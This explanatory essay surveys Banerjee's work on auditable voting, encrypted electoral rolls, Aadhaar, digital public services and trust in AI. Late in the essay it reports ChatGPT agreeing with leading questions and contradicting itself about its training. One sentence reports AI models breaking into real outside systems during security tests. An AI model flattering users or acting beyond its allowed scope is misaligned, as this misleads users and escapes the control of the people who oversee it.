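An audit can reveal that the paper and electronic counts disagree, but not which one is right. Banerjee worked on this problem with Prashant Agrawal, Sharma and Mahabir Prasad Jhanwar, a computer scientist at Ashoka. *OpenVoting*, which Agrawal, Tomer and colleagues presented at a conference in Luxembourg in October 2023, describes their system. The system finds the polling stations where the mismatch arose, so that only voters there need to vote again.

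It depends on a mixnet, a chain of servers that takes in encrypted votes, shuffles them and publishes the decrypted votes in a new order. Each server knows only its own part of the shuffle. An ordinary mixnet hides the connection between voters and votes completely, so nobody can find out where a disputed vote came from. Agrawal, Nakarmi and colleagues (2023), in *Traceable mixnets*, designed one that can answer two kinds of question:

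- Is this encrypted vote one of these decrypted votes?
- Did this decrypted vote come from one of these encrypted votes?

The servers prove each answer without revealing anything else, and do not learn it themselves.

In OpenVoting, each ballot has two halves. The left half has a ballot number and the candidates' names, in an order that depends on the number. The right half has an encrypted code for each row and no names. Suppose the candidates are Alice (0), Bob (1) and Carol (2). The number of the candidate on each row is the remainder after dividing (ballot number + row) by 3. On ballot 302, row 0 is Carol, row 1 is Alice and row 2 is Bob.

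To vote for Alice, a voter chooses row 1 on a device that prints "1" on both halves of the ballot but cannot read it. She drops the left half into a box. An officer scans the right half, publishes the encrypted code for row 1 and returns that half to her as a receipt. The code contains 302 + 1 = 303, which leaves remainder 0, so the vote counts for Alice. The receipt does not reveal her vote, because row 1 is for other candidates on other ballots.

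Here are five invented ballots (real ballot numbers are far longer):

| Voter | Polling station | Ballot number | Row | Encrypted number | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | 302 | 1 | 303 | Alice |
| 2 | East | 517 | 0 | 517 | Bob |
| 3 | West | 205 | 0 | 205 | Bob |
| 4 | West | 811 | 2 | 813 | Alice |
| 5 | South | 640 | 2 | 642 | Alice |

The servers publish the five numbers in shuffled order, and Alice wins 3-2. But someone has altered the paper half of ballot 811 to show row 0, Bob's row, so he wins the paper count 3-2.

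1. The auditor adds the ballot number and row on each paper half and looks for the sum in the electronic list. Four match. The altered half gives 811, which is not there, and the electronic vote 813 has no paper partner.
2. The margin is one vote, so these failures could change the winner and the audit continues.
3. The auditor asks the servers whether 813 came from East, South or West. They prove that it came from West. The altered paper half also carries its polling station in concealed form, and one of the two bodies that made the ballots reveals that this too is West.
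4. The servers pick out the votes from the other stations, 303, 517 and 642, without showing which came from East and which from South. Alice leads 2-1.
5. West votes again, and officials add its new votes to the three.

The fifth step may be unnecessary. If voter 4 had checked her receipt against the published list, the auditor could ask whether 813 came from an encrypted vote with a matching receipt. If it did, that would be strong evidence that the paper was wrong.

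Recovery reduces secrecy because it makes West's totals public. Answering too many questions could also expose individual votes, so someone has to decide in advance which questions to allow. The servers must keep records of their shuffles to answer any questions, and anyone who later stole those records could learn the answers.

The guarantee also depends on people checking ballots and receipts at every station. If those checks had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing an error at each of 2,000 stations, the paper's formula would guarantee correct recovery with a probability of only about 80%. *OpenVoting* contributes a design and security proofs, so it is still unclear how voters and polling staff would cope with it.

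### Electoral rolls, Aadhaar and blockchain

An election needs an accurate list of voters as well as an accurate count. Banerjee wrote an end-note on electoral rolls for the Citizens' Commission's second volume in March 2021. That December, parliament passed a law allowing officials to collect voters' Aadhaar numbers, mainly to remove duplicate entries. He and Sharma criticised it in The Indian Express as "a bill passed in haste", and in 2022 he co-wrote a book chapter titled *Aadhaar-Voter ID Linkage Could Sink Indian Democracy*.

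In *Publicly auditable privacy-preserving electoral rolls*, Agrawal, Jhanwar and colleagues (2024) argue against a direct link on technical grounds. A shared number lets a party join the roll to other databases and work out who is likely to vote for whom. Britain's Conservative Party claimed 82% success in predicting its own voters from more than 400 social characteristics. A party with such profiles can target undecided voters or try to get its opponents' supporters removed from the roll. In *Taming the Elephant*, Agrawal (2024) adds that the public cannot verify how Aadhaar removes duplicates.

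Their alternative is an encrypted roll. Auditors decrypt a random sample and check those people on the ground. In a roll of a million, about 2,500 checks are enough to detect ineligible entries if they make up at least 2% of the roll. But sampling does not find duplicates. If 10,000 people appeared twice, a sample of 2,500 would probably not contain both entries for any of them. The design therefore gives each voter a unique election number that nobody can connect to their Aadhaar number.

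This solves the privacy problem better than the duplicate problem, because the election numbers are only as free of duplicates as Aadhaar. It also weakens democratic oversight of the roll. At present a party worker can read the roll and notice, without any expertise, that a street is missing. With an encrypted roll, voters can check their own entries, but parties would have to rely on statistics.

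Banerjee has also written against using blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, to protect elections. He compared it with a public bulletin board in a July 2021 article in The India Forum with Agrawal and Sharma, and he and Sharma followed this with *Blockchain and prudence* in February 2022. OpenVoting uses bulletin boards, and a blockchain would probably add little against the failures it is designed to catch. If an officer uploaded the wrong encrypted vote, a blockchain would preserve that vote, and it would not protect the paper from tampering. Agrawal, Tomer and colleagues argued in 2019 that voters' own phones and laptops are not safe enough to vote on, which is a further problem for voting from home.

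When the Election Commission proposed voting machines for people living away from their home constituencies, Banerjee (2023), in *Barking up the wrong tree*, welcomed the aim but thought the Commission had concentrated on the hardware. He asked how the public would know that nobody had voted both at home and away, and who would protect voters from pressure in a place with different politics. Counting votes where people cast them would also threaten secrecy, because a remote site might have only a few voters from any one constituency.

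## The move to Ashoka University and writing on AI

Banerjee's leave at Ashoka ended in May 2023, and he returned there permanently that September. He headed its computer science department during the leave and again after his return. His staff profile still listed him as head in July 2026, but the university's *Centre for Digitalisation, AI and Society* page listed him only as a professor that November, so it is unclear whether he still holds the post.

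### A school of computing

In *The proposed School of Advanced Computing and the road ahead*, written shortly before his return, Banerjee described a computing school for a liberal arts university. The school would apply the methods of computer science, including its results on what computers cannot do, to the natural and social sciences. Students would combine computing with another subject. He proposed three research centres: one to hold the university's data, one for health, and one for digitalisation and society.

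The first two are in tension with his work on privacy. The data centre would organise clinical, political, satellite and other data into a "common knowledge graph", and the health centre would relate individuals' diet, lifestyle and surroundings to their illnesses. Such research needs linked records, which he had called dangerous in the Aadhaar paper. His privacy architecture would permit it through approved programs, but the plan does not mention access controls.

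Ashoka University launched the school in March 2025 as the Ashoka School of Advanced Computing. It set out to raise 2.5 billion rupees for the school over five years and gave it four centres, including those for data and for digitalisation. A Centre for Digital Health replaced the health centre in Banerjee's plan, in which he had foreseen such a merger.

A year later, on 11 March 2026, Ashoka University announced a grant from Sunil Vachani, the chairman of the electronics manufacturer Dixon Technologies, and named the school after him, according to The Edict's *Ashoka University Announces Vachani School of Advanced Computing (VSAC)*. The first dean is Santanu Chaudhury, who had worked on next view planning at IIT Delhi. The university also announced a department of data science and AI, a major in computer science and AI, and up to 200 merit scholarships. The school has kept the combined degrees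 that Banerjee wanted, but it now puts more weight on AI than his plan did.

### The Centre and its founding argument

Banerjee started the Centre for Digitalisation, AI and Society in 2023 with Debayan Gupta, an assistant professor of computer science at Ashoka. Its patron is the Buimerc India Foundation. According to Ashoka University, the centre's advisers are two computer scientists, an economist and a physician, and its team includes a political scientist, a sociologist, a scholar of international relations and three practitioner fellows, two of them trained in law.

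The Centre aims to study large public systems, design trustworthy ones and persuade governments to adopt its standards. It began with a call for interdisciplinary projects, which the founders hoped would help researchers win larger grants elsewhere. In November 2026 it was again advertising a call for proposals. Ashoka University publishes a list of the Centre's commentaries, which has 16 items from 2023 or later. Banerjee wrote nine of these, and Gupta, Lipika Dey and Arun Sukumar wrote the others. The list also includes articles that Banerjee wrote years before the Centre existed.

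In *Whyfores and wherefores of the Centre for Digitisation, AI, and Society*, Banerjee and Gupta begin their case for the Centre by criticising governments for justifying digital systems with a "hopeful theory of public good", the belief that collecting data and acting on it will somehow do much good and little harm. They think this is not enough for India, where even rare cases can involve millions of people, often the most marginalised. Aadhaar has more than 1.3 billion people enrolled, so a fault affecting one in a thousand would affect more than 1.3 million.

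In his February 2024 discussion paper, Banerjee turned the complaint into a list of things to check. He considers incomplete analysis of use cases the most problematic part of large digital services. The designers of an identity check have to ask whether it is sound, meaning that it never accepts the wrong person, and complete, meaning that it never rejects the right one. No biometric check is perfectly sound or perfectly complete, so the designers have to measure both error rates and work out how each error affects people.

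The ration shop shows why this matters. A fingerprint reader scores how closely a print matches the stored one, and someone has to choose the score that counts as a match. Suppose that 100 million rightful households and 100,000 impostors try to collect rations each month (all the figures here are invented):

| Setting | Impostors accepted | Rightful households refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% (1,000) | 0.2% (200,000) |
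| Strict | 0.01% (10) | 2% (2 million) |

The strict setting prevents 990 more thefts a month but denies food to 1.8 million more households. A bank might accept a similar trade for large withdrawals, because a refused customer can come back with other documents. The trade would be indefensible in a ration shop unless households had another way to collect their food. But a dishonest shopkeeper could abuse that alternative by reporting failures that never happened, so the designers would have to analyse it too.

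The check may also miss the main kind of theft, because a shopkeeper can still hand over less grain than he records after a fingerprint matches. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, whose 2020 study the discussion paper cites, ran a large randomised trial in Jharkhand. They found that requiring biometric authentication did not by itself reduce leakage, and that beneficiaries who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number lost about a tenth of their benefits. This is good evidence for Banerjee's argument, since the government's theory of public good was plausible but wrong in an important respect.

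There is also a case for moving fast, and Banerjee makes much of it himself. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts, handled over 12 billion transactions in January 2024, worth more than 18 trillion rupees. He writes that it has "undeniably empowered" a large part of the working population. He also says digital records played a crucial role in supplying Covid vaccines and issuing certificates. UPI still has the faults he would have wanted its designers to address. Payments leave a trail, and users cannot prove that they paid without relying on the service providers. But delaying UPI for years to fix these faults would also have done harm, much of it to small traders.

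His standard is also hard to meet in full. He calls formal techniques for specifying and analysing use cases an open research problem, so a government that waited for them would launch nothing. A more workable rule would depend on what happens when the system fails. Someone whose UPI payment fails can often pay in cash, but a family turned away from its ration shop may have no other affordable food. The payment system could therefore reasonably launch first and improve later, while the ration system needs a pilot to count wrongful refusals and a fallback from the first day.

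### What machines can do

In his writing on AI, Banerjee makes claims about what models can do and when people should trust them. His claims about models' abilities have aged badly.

His writing on AI begins with *ChatGPT Interviewed* (Banerjee, 2023), an edited conversation with the chatbot that he published less than three months after OpenAI released it. He suggested to ChatGPT that it could reason only inductively, by generalising from examples. He also suggested that it was incapable of deduction, which derives what must follow from given premises, and of abduction, which proposes a hypothesis to explain an observation. ChatGPT agreed every time.

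These answers are weak evidence about ChatGPT's abilities. OpenAI had trained it using reinforcement learning from human feedback. ChatGPT first agreed that this was so, but when Banerjee pressed the point, it replied that the method was not a standard part of its training. Banerjee admitted that his questions were leading and wondered whether ChatGPT was "just mirroring my opinions and biases". He noted that two sessions had produced very consistent answers, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its users would also answer the same leading questions consistently.

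A month later, Banerjee (2023) made the argument in his own name in *The conundrum of ChatGPT*. He thought it unclear whether a model could ever learn deduction from examples. He was firmer about abduction, writing that such models cannot truly generate causal hypotheses because correlations alone do not reveal causes.

Banerjee (2024) sets out his views on AI most fully in *Can machines think?*, which The Hindu published that April. Although he has doubts about current AI, he argues that thinking machines must be possible because a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. It could therefore simulate the physical and chemical processes of a brain if someone understood them well enough to write the program.

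Banerjee then argues that nobody does. He writes that no amount of training data can produce an abstraction like the Pythagorean theorem, which people had to deduce. Deduction is not enough either, because most deductive problems take too much computing and scientific theories start as guesses. He also rejects the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so he thinks a judge would need an explanation of how the machine works. He expects a theory of intelligence to come from philosophy sooner than from computer science.

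By late 2026 the practical part of this argument had failed, because AI systems had produced deductions that could not have been copied from a textbook. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). In December a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s (Radar Digital, 2026, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*).

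Abduction has not held up as a dividing line either. A doctor who asks about a symptom, suspects a disease and orders a test to check is reasoning abductively. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) tested a system that worked through simulated cases this way. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials.

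Banerjee could reply that developers now train models not only to predict the next word but also by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the newer systems are not the purely inductive ones he described. He could also say that a correct diagnosis is not abduction "in a true sense", the phrase he used in 2023, but then his claim would no longer predict any task at which a model will fail. His point about the Turing test is sounder, although it has limits. A calculator and a printed table of sums give the same answer to every sum in the table, but a sum outside the table tells them apart. Unsolved problems test models in the same way, and the results show something about a model's ability even when nobody can explain how it works.

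His views had already shifted somewhat by June 2025. In *When Machines Imagine*, a longer survey for The India Forum (2025), he wrote that getting from the syntax of a language to its meaning "seems to be solved now, at least practically". He thought speech in local languages could open public services to people who cannot read. He still cited a new study by Apple researchers in which models from early 2025 failed on complex reasoning problems.

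### When to trust them

The same survey is much stronger on trust. An engineer can state what load a bridge will bear, but machine learning systems rarely come with a similar guarantee, even a probabilistic one. Developers usually test a model on data that resembles its training data. After release, the data changes with new equipment, users and populations, which is called distribution shift. The poor predictions for 2001 in Banerjee's satellite project were an example.

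More testing does not fully solve it. Calculating how often a model will fail requires knowing how likely each kind of input is, and nobody can list all the photographs or questions that the public might submit. Small changes to an input can also have unexpected effects. In a well-known experiment that he reproduces, researchers added imperceptible noise to a picture of a panda, and a model classified it as a gibbon.

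Banerjee sees a further weakness in language models, because their basic training rewards plausible text rather than true text. His examples include a lawyer who cited precedents that ChatGPT had made up. He doubts that leaving the final decision to a person is enough, since even doctors and pilots tend to trust a machine over their own judgment.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one group. Banerjee gives the example of a tool with a 3% error rate overall that performs very poorly for a minority. This could happen if the minority were 2% of the population and the tool had an error rate of 60% for them and 1.8% for everyone else.

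He adds that it is in general impossible to ensure fairness for all groups. The mathematics behind this is narrower than it sounds. Take a tool that flags suspected false claims for a benefit, in two invented groups of 100 claimants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 50 | 10 |
| False claims flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Honest claims flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 2 of 90 (2.2%) |

The tool catches 80% of false claims in both groups, and 80% of its flags are correct in both. But it wrongly flags honest claimants in group A nine times as often as in the other group. No adjustment can make all three rates equal while the groups differ in their share of false claims, unless the tool never flags an honest claim or never catches a false one. A tool can still be fair by some definitions, so an agency has to decide which kind of fairness matters most for the purpose, and it should do so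 openly.

Banerjee concludes that AI is best for exploratory research, "where there is little to lose and everything to gain", and for personal use by people trained in critical thinking. The events of 2026 support him. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is a strong result in mathematics, where a failed attempt does little harm, but a welfare office with the same success rate would harm many people. OpenAI also withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Microsoft's medical result is impressive, but it comes from simulated cases, and a clinic would still have to measure how the system performs on its own patients.

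His advice does not fully settle who is responsible for AI's mistakes. In 2023 he asked who should answer for a chatbot's errors and called it "simplistic and deeply problematic" to make users responsible for using it well. Two years later, the everyday use he considers safest still depends on a discerning user. More than a billion people now use AI, and most have had no training in checking it. For public services he recommends careful measurement and monitoring after deployment, which at least makes the organisation that chose the system responsible for checking it. He returned to the theme in July 2025 with *The Trust Deficit In Artificial Intelligence* for News18.

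### Proof and its limits

In May 2026 Banerjee and Gupta applied the same concern to security in an article for The Economic Times. According to Ashoka University's summary, *AI won't fix broken systems* (2026), they argued that AI speeds up attacks but that India's underlying problem is weak system design. The first claim is hard to dispute, since Anthropic (2026) disclosed four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests.

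Banerjee and Gupta divide the threat model into three layers: the use case, the design and the implementation. A ration system again shows how the layers differ.

- **Use case:** what the service is for, and whom it could harm even if everything worked as planned. A shopkeeper who learns that a customer is eligible for rations also learns that the customer is poor, however secure the system is.
- **Design:** how the parts exchange data and who holds which keys. The designers might prove that the shopkeeper's device receives only the answer "eligible" or "not eligible".
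- **Implementation:** the actual code, hardware and settings. A programmer might save every customer's fingerprint in an unprotected file while testing and forget to remove it.

The programmer's mistake doesn't invalidate the proof about the design, because the proof concerns messages between the parts, not files on a disk. The team could then prove that the code follows its specification exactly. But if the specification requires the program to refuse anyone whose fingerprint fails to match, the verified program will reliably turn away hungry people.

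Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program or design satisfies its specification, has also taken too much work for most software. In *seL4*, Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009) verified the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, and estimated that the proof took about 20 person-years. A national service runs on far more code, and engineers have to revise the proof whenever they change the part it covers.

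Banerjee and Gupta see AI as an aid here. It suits the task because a small, separate program checks every step of a proof and rejects any faulty one, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of OpenAI's mathematics papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Software proofs are often longer and duller than mathematical ones, which is a reason to expect AI to considerably reduce the work of writing them.

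Even if proofs became easier to produce, people would still have to decide what to prove. The checker confirms only that a proof establishes the stated property, not that officials chose the right property or considered an insider with a key. Many machine learning tasks also lack a usable specification, since nobody can define in code exactly which shadows on a mammogram are cancers. Engineers can still verify the ordinary software around a model. For instance, if a government decided that a family's rations should never be stopped on a model's output alone, engineers could prove that the welfare program's software follows that rule.
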